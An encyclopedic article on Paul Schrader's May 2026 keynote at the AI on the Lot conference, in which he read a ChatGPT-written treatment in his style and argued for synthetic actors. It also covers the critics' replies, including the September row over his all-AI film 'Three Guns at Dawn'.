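# Paul Schrader's keynote at the 2026 AI on the Lot conference and the backlash

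## Who Paul Schrader is and what AI on the Lot is

On 28 May 2026 the American screenwriter and director Paul Schrader gave the keynote address at AI on the Lot, an annual conference in Culver City, California, about artificial intelligence in film and television. The conference deals mostly with generative AI, software that learns patterns from existing examples and produces new text, images, sound or video. When Schrader announced on Facebook that he would speak, some fellow writers and artists reacted with open hostility, according to the press report *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* (2026). In the keynote, he read part of a treatment (a prose outline of a film's story, written before the screenplay) that the chatbot ChatGPT had produced in his style.

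### Schrader and his films

Schrader was 79 at the time and had worked in film for more than fifty years. He grew up in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in a strict Calvinist family that did not let him go to the cinema, then studied film at UCLA and worked as a critic in Los Angeles. He made his name with the screenplay of *Taxi Driver* (1976), which Martin Scorsese directed, and later wrote or co-wrote *Raging Bull* and *The Last Temptation of Christ* for Scorsese. He also directed films, including *American Gigolo* (1980), *Affliction* (1997) and *First Reformed* (2017), for which he received his first Academy Award nomination.

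Many of these films are about the same kind of man. *Paul Schrader's Lonely Men* (Forrester, 2025) lists the recurring elements: a lonely, tormented man, his room, the diary he keeps there, something that radicalises him, and the violence that follows. Schrader took the pattern from *Pickpocket* (1959), the French director Robert Bresson's film about a petty thief. In *Taxi Driver* the man is Travis Bickle, a sleepless Vietnam veteran who drives a New York cab at night, fails to assassinate a politician, shoots a pimp instead and ends up a public hero. In *First Reformed* he is the pastor of a small church whose son died in Iraq and who prepares to blow himself up over climate change. In *The Card Counter* (2021) he is a gambler who once tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and in *Master Gardener* (2022) he is a horticulturist who used to be a white supremacist.

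Guilt is especially important in the later films. In *The Transcendental Style in the Films of Paul Schrader*, Huerta Floriano and Medina-Contreras (2025) read the last three as stories of middle-aged men who carry heavy guilt and finally accept grace, which comes through romantic love. Schrader has described the earlier films as portraits of the same man getting older: an angry taxi driver in his twenties, a narcissistic gigolo in his thirties, and an anxious drug dealer in his forties.

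In a 2023 interview, BFI's *The Gospel of Paul Schrader*, he explained how he builds such a story. He starts from a personal problem (for *Taxi Driver*, the loneliness of young men) and looks for an occupation that can stand for it, preferably one that viewers have a clichéd idea of. The film then stays only with this man. Viewers hear his diary, follow his routine and come to identify with him. About 50 minutes in, he does something slightly odd, then something odder. By an hour and a quarter, he is behaving in ways they cannot condone, but they already like him. Schrader called this "the Taxi Driver formula".

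In the same interview, Schrader attributed much of a film's effect to what it leaves out. He compared two ideas in a film to two wires. Current jumps between them when they are close, but if they touch, the viewer has nothing to do. *Master Gardener*, for example, never explains why its hero turned on the white supremacists. Anyone can copy the room, the diary and the disreputable job, but the imitation could still leave the viewer nothing to work out, so "in the style of Paul Schrader" is a harder test than it first looks.

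### His statements on AI before the keynote

Schrader posts often on Facebook, mostly film criticism, and has discussed AI there and in interviews since at least 2023. RealClearBooks' *A Conversation With Paul Schrader* (2023) opens in May of that year with him asking the interviewer, "Do you use AI?", and showing a generated picture of a bald and sickly Richard Gere on his phone. During that year's writers' strike, he wrote that the Writers Guild feared AI less than it feared not getting paid. He added, according to Geo News' *Paul Schrader adds his two cents to AI writing amid WGA strike*, that ChatGPT could write a good episode of the police series *CSI: Vegas* in seconds by drawing on twenty years of old ones. But a profile by The Ringer (2024) mentioned that he had also complained that AI was blurring ethical and artistic lines.

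Schrader's posts about AI drew wide attention in January 2025. On 17 January he wrote that he was "stunned" after asking ChatGPT for an idea for a Paul Schrader film, then for one in the style of each of twelve other directors, including Ingmar Bergman, John Ford and David Lynch. He said every idea was good, original and fleshed out, and asked why writers should spend months searching for what AI could provide in seconds. The Independent's *Taxi Driver writer Paul Schrader asked ChatGPT for film ideas* collected other posts from around the same time. In one, he said he had sent ChatGPT an old script and within five seconds received notes as good as or better than any he had been given by a film executive. In another, he wrote that AI was smarter than he was, and compared the moment to 1997, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov realised that the computer Deep Blue was going to beat him.

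Some of his followers wondered whether someone had hacked his account. Others objected that the requests worked only because Lynch and Ford had existed to be imitated. TheWrap's *Paul Schrader 'Stunned' by ChatGPT's Movie Ideas* made the same objection and added that a Lynchian idea is still a long way from a film as good as Lynch's. The objection counts against calling the ideas "original", but it matters less for Schrader's practical question, since a producer looking for a Ford-like idea may not care where it came from.

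By October 2025 he was talking about whole films made with AI, not just ideas. He told Vanity Fair that the first AI feature was only two years away, which would put it in late 2027, and that he had a script that would be perfect for it. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature* quotes his reasoning. He argued that a novelist conveys a character's reaction through a code of words and an actor through a code of their own, while a filmmaker with AI becomes a "pixelator" who can create the face and sculpt the emotion on it directly. On this account AI is "just a tool", but it does the actor's part of the work. The A.V. Club pointed out that Schrader's hypothetical film would still have a man writing the script.

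In the same interview he said that AI writes better "coverage" than the average human. Ganz (2025), in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*, took this to mean film reviews. In the film industry the word normally means a reader's report on a submitted script, which better fits Schrader's explanation that a human reader can often sense that whoever is paying wants a favourable verdict.

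The last of these episodes came just before the conference. *Paul Schrader Tried Courting an AI Girlfriend* (Coplan, 2026), published on 20 May, reported a Facebook post in which Schrader described signing up for an online AI companion. He asked it about its programming, its creation and how explicit it could be. It answered evasively and ended the conversation when he persisted. He called the experiment a disappointment. His wife of 42 years, the actress Mary Beth Hurt, had died that spring.

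### The conference

AI on the Lot is named after the studio lot, the walled site where a film company has its stages. Mike Gioia, Ian Eck and Todd Terrazas founded the conference, and AI LA, a nonprofit that Terrazas directs, runs it. The first edition, on 16 May 2023, lasted one afternoon and evening, judging by the listing in MIT Media Lab's *AI on the Lot* (2023). Hollywood's writers had gone on strike two weeks earlier, partly over AI. Gioia told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that the founders wanted to bring together filmmakers, effects artists, technology companies and researchers who otherwise never talked to each other.

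Six hundred people came that year. Studio executives took notes in the audience but did not speak, according to TheWrap's *The Great Pivot* (2025), and they kept quiet again in 2024, when attendance reached 850. In 2025 the organisers counted 1,256 people, and executives from Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television company, discussed their use of generative AI on stage. Terrazas called it the first panel there from a major studio. In 2026 Amazon MGM supported the conference, and part of it took place on the company's lot. Attendance nearly doubled to 2,460, according to the organisers' figure cited in Kay's *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference* (2026).

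AI on the Lot draws a professional crowd. The organisers' event page advertised two days of talks, workshops and product demonstrations, and listed filmmakers, start-ups, media executives, investors and software developers among the expected attendees. Established directors also attended in 2026, including Gareth Edwards (*Jurassic World: Rebirth*) and David Slade (*30 Days of Night*). The press report on the keynote describes some attendees as eager to try new tools and others as worried that they could no longer safely ignore AI.

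The conference also exists to promote AI in film. Terrazas described its purpose as "education and promotion" in TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes*. When Culver City's council voted on 9 March 2026 to back the organisation, Gioia told CGTN that the point was "legitimizing AI". He wants the city, whose motto is "The Heart of Screenland", to become the capital of AI film. Having Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, on the programme presumably helps that effort. Because the conference promotes AI, its attendance figures reflect interest among people who build, sell or expect to use these tools, and are poor evidence of what the rest of Hollywood thinks.

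### How the software works

The company OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model. To build such a model, developers gather an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program with billions of adjustable numbers then goes through the text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token. When the program gives the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability. Over trillions of tokens, the numbers come to encode grammar, many facts, and habits of style and plot. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and ratings of its output, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing a text.

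To write text, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, the software picks one of the likelier candidates and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A request for a Paul Schrader film shifts the probabilities towards whatever accompanied his name in the training text. That may include his screenplays, but it will also include reviews, plot summaries and interviews in which he explains the formula himself. Current chatbots can also search the web and work from the pages they find. A convincing imitation is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a model's training text contained his scripts.

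Most video generators use a method called diffusion. Developers take clips with written descriptions, add random noise to them, like the static on an old television, and train a network to estimate the noise. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and a description. The network estimates the noise and the software removes a little of it, and they repeat this many times until a picture that fits the description remains. The network handles the frames of a short clip together, which helps keep a face or a coat consistent between frames. This is harder across the hundreds of shots in a feature, so filmmakers often supply reference images as well. They can also start from existing footage and have the software change the light, the set or the performer.

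Both kinds of software are trained on other people's work, which is a legal problem for studios as well as a moral one. Some developers now sell "clean" models, trained only on licensed material. Adobe, for instance, trains Firefly on its own stock images. Rachel Joy-Victor, co-founder of the AI studio FBRC AI, told TheWrap in 2025 that her company could do nothing unless it could prove that its systems contained no copyrighted material.

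### Synthetic actors, digital replicas and the 2023 strikes

A synthetic actor is an AI-generated screen character that does not copy any single real performer. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, a generated young woman who caused an uproar in September 2025 after reports that talent agents were interested in signing her. In a statement that Ganz quotes, SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a computer-generated character that drew on the work of countless performers without permission or payment.

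A digital replica is a copy of a real performer's face, body or voice made with AI or other computer techniques. At the 2026 conference, the audio company ElevenLabs announced a deal to license the voice and likeness of the late Marvel Comics writer Stan Lee for uses such as narrating audiobooks.

The practical difference between a replica and a synthetic actor is consent. The person a replica is based on, or that person's heirs, can refuse or name a price. A synthetic actor may have been trained on the work of thousands of performers, none of whom can easily identify their share in the result. Investors also want to know whether a synthetic actor could ever be bankable, the film industry's word for an actor whose name alone persuades them to finance a film.

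Many current projects are hybrid productions, which combine human performers with AI-generated images, sets or effects. One example is *The Old Stories: Moses*, a 2026 series with Ben Kingsley. Its actors performed in front of large screens while AI generated the scenery almost in real time, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood's AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

AI was already a labour issue by then. In 2023, writers and actors struck together for the first time in 60 years, partly over AI. Snow (2026) recalls in *Hollywood's AI war cools off* that studios had wanted to scan extras and reuse their likenesses indefinitely, and to feed scripts into models that could draft or edit. Both unions won contract limits on AI that year and further rules in their 2026 agreements.

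## What Schrader said and the case he made

Schrader spoke on a soundstage at the Amazon MGM lot on Thursday morning, the second day of the conference. The fullest account is *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference*, apparently a repost of a Los Angeles Times article. IndieWire covered the talk in Welk's *Paul Schrader Reviews ChatGPT's Attempt at Writing a Paul Schrader Film* and Deadline in Hayes's *Paul Schrader Predicts AI-Generated Protagonists Will Become Box Office Stars*, and other sites reworked some of this coverage. The accounts agree on the substance but differ in wording and sometimes on facts, such as whether the conference lasted two days (Kay) or three (the fullest account). Several of Schrader's lines appear in two slightly different versions, so the published quotations are probably close to what he said but not exact.

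### Old wine and the monster

Schrader began with the hostile comments that had followed his Facebook announcement. He told the audience that some were insulting and that people had reacted "as if I shot the family dog", which drew laughter. He does not answer the critics' objections in any of the published quotations.

Schrader first argued from history that artists and technology have developed together, from Greek statues through the printing press to synthesizers and digital filmmaking. He said artists had "plenty of old wine" and only needed new bottles. This reverses the Gospel warning against pouring new wine into old wineskins, which Schrader would know from his upbringing. He seems to have meant that the stories already exist and each generation finds new equipment to tell them with.

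This argument works well against people who reject AI only because a machine is involved, since few of them would give up digital cameras or electronic scores. But the tools he listed left much of the work to people. A printing press copies a text somebody has already written, and a digital camera records a performance somebody gives. The synthesizer comes closest to AI because it let composers record something like a string section without hiring one, but they still had to write the notes.

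Schrader apparently agreed that the comparison has limits, because he also described AI as fundamentally different from earlier tools and more destabilising. He said artists "are barely keeping a step ahead of the monster". Judging from the experiment he went on to describe, the difference is that ChatGPT had supplied a story and a voice, which in his metaphor are the wine rather than the bottle.

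Schrader treated AI as both a tool and a competitor. He had done the same in January 2025, in a post quoted by Elizabeth Stanton of Fox News. He praised AI's "more efficient ways to execute" ideas, then called this "an existential moment".

### The treatment

Schrader spent much of the keynote on one experiment. He had asked ChatGPT, which he calls "Alex Indigo" (the initials are AI), for a film idea in his own style, and he read aloud parts of the treatment it wrote. The treatment, *The Collection Agency*, is about a lonely debt collector who once campaigned against pornography. He becomes obsessed with a younger cam girl, a woman who performs for paying viewers over a webcam, and spirals into moral collapse.

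Other accounts add details and differ on the title. Geo.tv (2026) also calls it *The Collection Agency*, but describes the hero as a Catholic medical debt collector with a secret. In Meade County Messenger's *Paul Schrader and the AI Conundrum*, the title is *The Collection Agent*, the hero is Elias Vane, and his new obsession is somehow connected to a tragedy two decades earlier. Welk and Particle.news' *Paul Schrader Says Fully AI Protagonists Could Become Box‑Office Stars* also use *The Collection Agent*.

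Counting sources doesn't settle the title, because Meade County Messenger appears to have rewritten the IndieWire report and a listener could easily mistake one word for the other. *Agent* would fit Schrader's habit of naming a film after its hero's job, as in *Taxi Driver*, *American Gigolo* and *The Card Counter*, but that is weak evidence too. The plot details are compatible, and together they describe a Catholic ex-campaigner who collects medical debts, hides something that happened twenty years ago, and encounters it again, perhaps through a woman on a screen.

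That is recognisably Schrader's kind of story. The hero is alone, has a disreputable job that viewers think they understand, and carries guilt from long ago, like the former torturer in *The Card Counter*. The anti-pornography crusade recalls *Hardcore* (1979), in which a strict Calvinist from Grand Rapids searches the sex trade for his missing daughter. The Catholicism is slightly unusual for Schrader, who more often writes about the Protestantism he grew up with.

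Schrader concluded from the likeness that ChatGPT "had been reading my scripts" and had read everything he ever wrote in about a minute. Taken literally, this is probably wrong. A chatbot that searches the web while answering usually retrieves only a few pages, and the model could have picked up his formula from reviews and interviews. Schrader saw a good imitation but was guessing about its source, which matters to anybody who thinks OpenAI should have asked him first.

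He was also struck by the speed. Schrader normally spends four to six months testing an idea, discarding parts and refining the rest until it either gets stronger or fails, while ChatGPT took seconds. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's advantage, because Schrader spends much of that time finding out whether the idea is any good, and ChatGPT had skipped that stage. Schrader seems to have done a little of that testing himself. The Meade County Messenger reports that he went on to explore character names and possible scenes with ChatGPT, and picked "Elias Vane" partly because it sounded biblical.

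A producer could reply that speed also changes the testing. If an idea takes seconds, the producer can ask for a hundred and develop one. Someone still has to choose which one, and a writer with fifty years' experience may be very good at that. But a studio needs far fewer people to choose ideas than to invent them, so this version of the argument is still bad news for most writers.

Schrader said that if he sent the treatment out, people would call it "second-rate Schrader", and they would be right. He added that it would be first-rate Schrader "soon enough" and was already first-rate *NCIS*, the long-running American police series about naval investigators. StreamingMeme's *Paul Schrader says ChatGPT drafted a film idea in his style* (2026), a summary of the IndieWire report, gives a milder verdict, "not bad". The two verdicts are compatible, since an idea can be not bad and still fall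 short of the writer it imitates.

When Schrader says "second-rate", he is judging an actual text, and he knows the original better than anyone. His "soon enough" is a forecast, and the published accounts give no date or reason for it. His joke about *NCIS* also makes a claim, similar to one he made about *CSI: Vegas* in 2023. He seems to think that software will master the most formulaic writing first and then move on to less formulaic work. If so, his own films are in more danger than their reputation suggests, because they also follow a formula, which he has explained in public.

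His earlier remarks give the forecast some support. In 2023 he discussed a police series, in 2025 ideas in the manner of famous directors, and later a treatment he could read to a large audience. But his ratings don't rise steadily. TheWrap reported that he called the 2025 ideas original and fleshed out, which is higher praise than "second-rate", although the models had improved a lot in between. Perhaps a short idea is easier to admire than a treatment, or perhaps he judges imitation Schrader more strictly than imitation Ford. The last step may also be the hardest, because it is easy to check that a story has a lonely man and a guilty secret but much harder to say what it lacks when it has both. One man's opinion of a text in his own style isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and blind comparisons by other readers would be better evidence.

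### Reshoots, extras and music

Schrader was more plainly enthusiastic about production. He described an AI-assisted project in which he and his collaborators could change scenes, shots and even the actors' appearance almost instantly, without bringing the actors back or rebuilding the set. Such changes are expensive on an ordinary film. A director who discovers during editing that a scene needs another angle has to bring back the cast and crew, match the light and the costumes, and pay for all of it again. Many directors on small budgets leave the scene as it is instead.

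It is also the only first-hand evidence about filmmaking with AI in the accounts of the keynote. Geo.tv mentions that he was reworking an old script with generative tools, which may be the same project. He didn't have to call the actors back, so the project must have been a hybrid production that used actors as well as AI. It therefore supports his claim about cheap changes but is little evidence of whether audiences would accept a film with no actors.

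Schrader began his remark about extras with *Wicked*, the 2024 film musical, which he had recently watched on an aeroplane. He asked why studios were paying extras $180 a day "when they look so plastic anyway". He said studios also have to clothe and feed them and listen to them complain about the heat, and asked, "Why don't we just make them?" Some of the audience laughed a little nervously.

In the fullest account, the passage ends with that question and reads as a provocation. Jedi News' *Star Wars Director Gareth Edwards Comes Out in Favour of Using AI*, which quotes the Deadline report, includes Schrader's answer: "We can and we will." That answer makes the joke a forecast. The longer version is probably right, since a reporter is more likely to drop a short sentence than to invent one.

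Schrader's argument for replacing extras is a serious one. An extra has no lines, the camera rarely stays on one, and the director wants the audience to look at somebody else. If viewers already find a crowd of real people artificial, a generated crowd doesn't have to be very good to replace it. Because Schrader counted food, costumes and trouble as well as wages, the daily rate understates what he thinks a studio could save, whether or not $180 is the right figure.

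The weak point in his case is the word "plastic". A crowd in a musical about the land of Oz may look artificial because the director wanted it to, or because of the costumes, the lighting and the small screen on an aeroplane seat. Schrader gave no reason to blame the extras, and one film is a poor sample. A contemporary drama set in a busy restaurant, by contrast, would need background performers who look like ordinary people eating dinner.

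Geo.tv reports that he also suggested AI could replace composers on true-crime documentaries, and Particle.news reports that he proposed using it to revive old television properties. As with *NCIS*, the buyer in these cases wants something close to what already exists. That makes them better examples for his argument than an ambitious film would be, but success with them would prove less about whether AI could make such a film.

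### The synthetic star

Schrader's largest claim was that the commercial future of AI lies less in effects than in the people on screen. Geo.tv quotes him as saying the "real tip of the spear" would be a profitable film with a wholly AI-generated protagonist, "not a hybrid". That is a fairly clear test, but the published quotations give no deadline for it, although in October 2025 he had expected the first AI feature within two years.

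This put him at odds with much of the conference. *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026) describes several speakers who presented AI as a tool that humans must wield, meant to help skilled people do their jobs. Albert Cheng, the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios, was sceptical of wholly synthetic stars, and Schrader told the audience that Cheng was "just afraid".

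Schrader expects viewers to care about such a star. He said "carbon-based fools" like us will spend money "empathizing and caring about silicon-based creations". His earlier comparison between AI filmmakers and novelists, which My Central Oregon's *Paul Schrader says he has 'a perfect script' for an AI-generated film* also covered, suggests a reason. People grieve for characters in novels while knowing that nobody has died. If the feeling depends only on what viewers see and hear, it doesn't require a living actor. But it may depend on more than that, since many people also follow actors' lives between films.

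Schrader said the money would come from sequels. Once a film succeeds, audiences will want another, and he said the studio already knows where its synthetic actor lives: "he works for nothing and he works 24 hours a day". A studio can hire an unknown human actor cheaply, but after a hit the audience wants that actor back, and the actor's agent can raise the price. The actor may also age, fall ill or prefer to do a play. With a synthetic star, the studio would keep the extra money that popularity brings and could schedule the next film whenever it liked. That would be worth far more than the wages it saved on the first film, which helps explain why Schrader cared so much about a synthetic protagonist.

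"For nothing" is an exaggeration, because someone has to pay for the computing and for the people who plan, select and repair each shot.

His own example raises a more serious difficulty, which is consent. In the fullest account, he imagined a "Clint Eastwood-type figure". In the version that Jedi News carries, he also explained that a filmmaker could get one by describing the new Eastwood to the software without naming him, and that the result "comes up as Clint Eastwood". Even if the name is left out, such a character is hardly a synthetic actor any more, but close to a digital replica of a real man, made without asking for his consent.

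The trick would also weaken the business case. If a description is enough to produce an Eastwood, a rival studio could describe the new star and produce someone very similar. The first studio would then have to rely on the law, marketing or the character's stories to keep its star exclusive. Schrader's argument works best for a face that audiences recognise and competitors cannot copy, but he didn't explain how a studio would get one.

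Schrader called the audience fools and included himself, which suggested that he finds the prospect faintly ridiculous as well as profitable. Even so, he said in September 2026 that he was ready to make a film with AI-generated characters in place of actors, according to The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*. Asked about the effect on employment, he replied, "Those jobs are gone, babe."

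### "It combines"

In the same keynote, Schrader denied that AI is creative. "AI does not create — it combines," he said, arguing that it has to get an idea from somewhere that idea already exists. He raised the objection that artists do the same and granted that it was valid "to a degree", but said that an artist still has to "come up with something".

This is hard to square with January 2025, when he called ChatGPT's ideas original. It also seems to conflict with his forecast, because software that can only recombine old material might always be second-rate. The forecast could still be right if a first-rate Schrader script requires nothing he hasn't already done. He has supplied the lonely man, the job, the guilt and the way of telling it, and a program might one day arrange them as well as he does. On this view, it still could not have written the first such script, when there was nothing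 of his to combine. AI would then be a greater threat to established artists who keep working in a familiar manner than to artists doing something new.

Schrader's best-known script, though, shows why it is hard to separate creating from combining. He took the pattern of *Taxi Driver* from Bresson's *Pickpocket* and moved it to a New York cab, and few people consider the result second-hand. One explanation is that combining old things can produce something new, in which case AI may be able to do it too. Another is that Schrader added his own loneliness at the time, which was in no earlier film. He seems to favour the second, since he still tells writers to start from a personal problem. That gives human writers a role he thinks software can't fill, but audiences may not notice the difference or pay for it.

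### Film schools and the broken horse

Schrader's one direct recommendation was for film schools. "What do we have film schools for?" he asked. He said that if he ever ran one, he would start by hiring "a bunch of techies", because a school won't keep its students "by showing them old movies". His stated reason was about keeping students enrolled rather than making them better directors.

The advice has some merit. Students can watch old films at home, while good technical teaching is harder to find, and graduates who have never used the tools will be at a disadvantage if employers expect them to know them. But Schrader's own career shows the value of old movies, since he found his formula in one. And if AI only combines what already exists, a young director who wants to make something new should know what already exists. Schrader gives no reason why a school couldn't hire technical teachers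 and still show Bresson.

He ended by saying that he would turn 80 in July and didn't have much to fear, because he could "ride into that cinematic sunset on the broken horse called movies". Geo.tv quotes the phrase as "that old broken horse we call movies". The image goes back to a remark of his from 2006, sixteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He evidently thought cinema was in poor shape by then, so he can't have been blaming AI for all of the damage.

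Schrader thought younger filmmakers would not be able to follow his path. "You're going to have to find another way," he told them. The published accounts include no suggestion of what that way might be, apart from the remark about techies.

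## Who criticised Schrader and why

The criticism came in three bursts during 2026. In May people on Facebook objected to Schrader's agreeing to speak, though almost nothing from that month is on record. In June several film writers asked why older directors were taking up AI. The loudest reaction came in September, after Schrader said he "didn't need Black actors" for a film he planned to make with AI-generated ones. By then critics were attacking him by name, and he was answering some of them.

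### The Facebook replies

The only available description of the May replies is Schrader's own. *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* attributes them to fellow writers and artists but doesn't name or quote any of them. Schrader told his audience that there had been "a lot of negative comments". He told the story as a joke to a friendly crowd, and his line about the family dog conveys how angry people were but not what they argued.

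When Schrader praised ChatGPT's film ideas in January 2025, Christian Becker, a producer on *The Drew Barrymore Show*, replied in the comments with a calm argument about where such ideas come from. Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood* quoted his reply at length. Some of the May replies might have been similar, but that is a guess.

### June: *Backrooms* and the older directors

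Around the time of the keynote, the 20-year-old director Kane Parsons had a hit with his first film, *Backrooms*, a horror story developed from his own YouTube videos. While promoting it, he told *The Australian* that he would probably make generative AI "disappear forever" if he could do so by snapping his fingers. He said that he did not enjoy using the tools and that doing so "defeats the purpose entirely for me". Dunn reports in *‘Backrooms’ Director Kane Parsons Says Using AI ‘Defeats the Purpose’ of Filmmaking* that Parsons accepted AI might make some effects work less laborious, but found this hard to discuss objectively while so much harm was already happening. He called generative AI a symptom of "cultural and economic rot". He does want to depict AI imagery in his films, such as the generated billboards he sees in the street, but without using AI to make it.

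Parsons was speaking generally and not replying to Schrader, but others compared the two. Alison Foreman of IndieWire did so within days of the keynote, in *The Generational Divide in Filmmaking*. She contrasted film legends such as Schrader with Parsons, who had put off his college applications to finish the film and could discuss its shots, effects and sound in detail. She asked why the older filmmakers were turning to AI instead of mentoring the next generation.

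Much of the anger that month was directed at Martin Scorsese, who had become an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs and endorsed its software for making storyboards, the sketches that show a crew how a director imagines each shot. The critic Sonny Bunch attacked this in The Bulwark's *The Thoughtlessness of AI Filmmaking*, which defended Parsons and did not mention Schrader. Far Out's *Why are older directors so excited about AI?* discussed both Scorsese and Schrader, but its examples of Schrader's enthusiasm were his January 2025 post and his failed AI girlfriend, not the keynote.

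The generational explanation is weaker than it looks. Far Out's list includes Ridley Scott and James Cameron, both over 70, and the writer placed them "arguably on the right side of history" because of how they use or discuss AI. Movieguide quoted Zack Snyder, who is twenty years younger than Schrader, urging filmmakers to learn what AI can do. Gareth Edwards, who came to AI on the Lot, is younger still. One gifted 20-year-old and a few famous men are too few to show a trend, although age may well affect how much a director has to lose.

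### September: *Three Guns at Dawn*

Schrader wrote *Three Guns at Dawn*, the script behind the September row, during the 2023 strikes. It is a crime film about three Black brothers in South Central Los Angeles who hate one another. One is a corrupt police officer, one is a drug dealer, and the third is a serial killer in some accounts and a sex offender in others. Antoine Fuqua, who directed *Training Day*, joined as producer. World of Reel (2023) reported in December that Fuqua had sold the script to Netflix and wanted Schrader to direct it. Schrader feared accusations of "cultural appropriation" and suggested sharing the job with a Black co-director.

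On 4 September 2026, AV Club reported on an interview Schrader had given to The Hollywood Reporter. He was at the Venice Film Festival to present another film. He had "reconfigured" a noir about three brothers around "AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors". The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With* (2026) covered the plan the same day. Fuqua had left by then, but accounts differ on whether he dropped out because Schrader had committed to AI or Schrader turned to AI after Fuqua left.

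The remark that caused most of the backlash came two days later, in The Playlist's *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI* (2026). Schrader said that every Black actor who was sent the script turned it down because it had "no good Black people" in it. The project "sort of died", he said. "But then AI came along, and I didn't need Black actors."

Several writers didn't believe Schrader. Matt Schimkowitz, in The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie*, replied that plenty of actors would be glad to appear in anything, let alone a crime drama by the writer of *Taxi Driver*. Gizmodo's *Paul Schrader Would Rather Use AI Than Just Not Be Racist* observed that even the conservative media company The Daily Wire finds people to play crude stereotypes. Donaldson (2026), in *Paul Schrader's AI Love Takes a Very Gross Turn*, pointed out that Schrader had cast his recent films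 without difficulty, and concluded that either the script must be very bad or he wanted an excuse to cut jobs. They all reasoned from how actors usually behave, and none cited an actor who had read the script. The charge of racism therefore rests on a short plot summary and on how Schrader talked about the actors.

Schrader then gave the magazine *MovieMaker* a different explanation, quoted in *‘Taxi Driver’ Writer Paul Schrader Says AI Means He ‘Didn’t Need Black* (Giacomazzo, 2026). He said he and Fuqua could have found Black performers, but not three whose names would attract financing: "We couldn't find three BANKABLE Black actors to sign on." He had later rewritten the brothers as white men and had the same problem. "AI actors need not be bankable," he added.

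This is more believable than what he told The Playlist, because a film with three equal leads needs three stars who will agree to share top billing. It also fits the announcement of 4 September, before the backlash, in which he contrasted his AI characters with "name actors" rather than with actors in general. But it contradicts his claim that no Black actors wanted the parts, and it makes race much less important to the story than he had made it. It also leaves open whether the brothers in the AI version will be Black.

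The filmmaker Boots Riley called it "a f*cking lie" that Black actors would not play criminals. His own film *I Love Boosters*, released that year, is a counterexample, since it follows three Black women who steal luxury goods. Giacomazzo's article is inconsistent about which of Schrader's explanations Riley meant. Riley more likely meant the original one, since a film about Black thieves has no bearing on whether three stars were available. Schrader replied that Riley's "fun-loving shoplifters" were nothing like a corrupt policeman, a drug lord and a serial sexual predator.

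Schrader had a point about the shoplifters, because an actor might happily play a charming thief but turn down a rapist. But Fuqua's own *Training Day* is a closer example, since Denzel Washington, a very bankable star, won an Academy Award for playing its murderous, corrupt detective. Riley was right that the general claim is false. The particular stars who received this script may still have disliked it, though Schrader hasn't named any of them.

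He also gave a third account of the film, describing it as a technical experiment. He told *MovieMaker* or another interviewer (Giacomazzo doesn't make clear which) that he was making it less for the story than because he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities". He said he had three projects without AI lined up and would start shooting the first in October. The AV Club had given a slightly different list a few days earlier: a film with human actors, then *The Doors of Perception*, with about 15 minutes of AI-generated drug visions, and finally *Three Guns at Dawn*. In both versions he still planned to work with actors. His curiosity is compatible with a lack of financing, since he had little to lose by experimenting on a script he couldn't get made any other way.

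By December the film was apparently still in preparation. On 21 November the Greek magazine LiFO published *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026) ("Paul Schrader is preparing a new film with AI"), which quoted him as saying he was opening a monster's cage. The headline doesn't name the film, but *Three Guns at Dawn* is the only all-AI project he had announced. Nobody outside the production could judge the film yet, so the arguments about it concern the plan.

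### Imitation needs originals

Most of the critics' objections apply to both the keynote and the film *Three Guns at Dawn*. Only the complaint that actors lose the power to refuse a role depends on the film.

In January 2025, Becker argued that ChatGPT could produce a Schrader or Tarantino idea only because those writers had "put their work out there first". This comment fits the keynote best, since Schrader built the talk around an imitation of himself. Schrader more or less conceded the point on stage when he said that AI only combines, and he also said that ChatGPT was writing "in my tongue".

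Donaldson regards the software as dependent on "stolen work", including Schrader's. Schrader doesn't seem to mind, but he can waive only his own claim, not those of the thousands of less famous writers who may have contributed to the same model. His published remarks don't address writers who do mind.

Becker also predicted that writers who let software supply their ideas will not do the work of finding their own voice, and that "we won't get any new voices to emerge because AI won't even know them". If he is right, AI would slowly run out of new voices to imitate. Schrader's best remark on this, that an artist still has to "come up with something", seems closer to agreeing with Becker than rebutting him.

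A better reply is that people don't write only because it is efficient. Schrader wrote *Taxi Driver* out of loneliness, and a chatbot that produces plots in seconds would not have removed it. New voices will probably keep appearing, but Becker's prediction is more convincing about their careers. Many screenwriters learn the trade on routine television, and if ChatGPT is already "first-rate *NCIS*", as Schrader believes, studios would cut those jobs first, so new writers may have trouble making a living.

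### Whether artists can delegate intention

Parsons explained on Matt Belloni's podcast, which Bunch quotes, why a small amount of AI is enough to spoil a film for him. He likes to search the background of a shot for details, because somebody put them there and they might mean something. If he learns that software filled in one of them, he sees that detail as arbitrary and has to assume that almost any other choice in the film could be too. He then stops looking, even at work that people did with great care.

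Parsons is hard to dismiss as afraid of computers, because he made his early *Backrooms* videos largely with Blender, a free 3D animation program. His sets were often as artificial as anything AI produces, but he had to decide what went into them. Schrader's argument about old wine and new bottles works against people who distrust every new machine, so it doesn't apply to Parsons.

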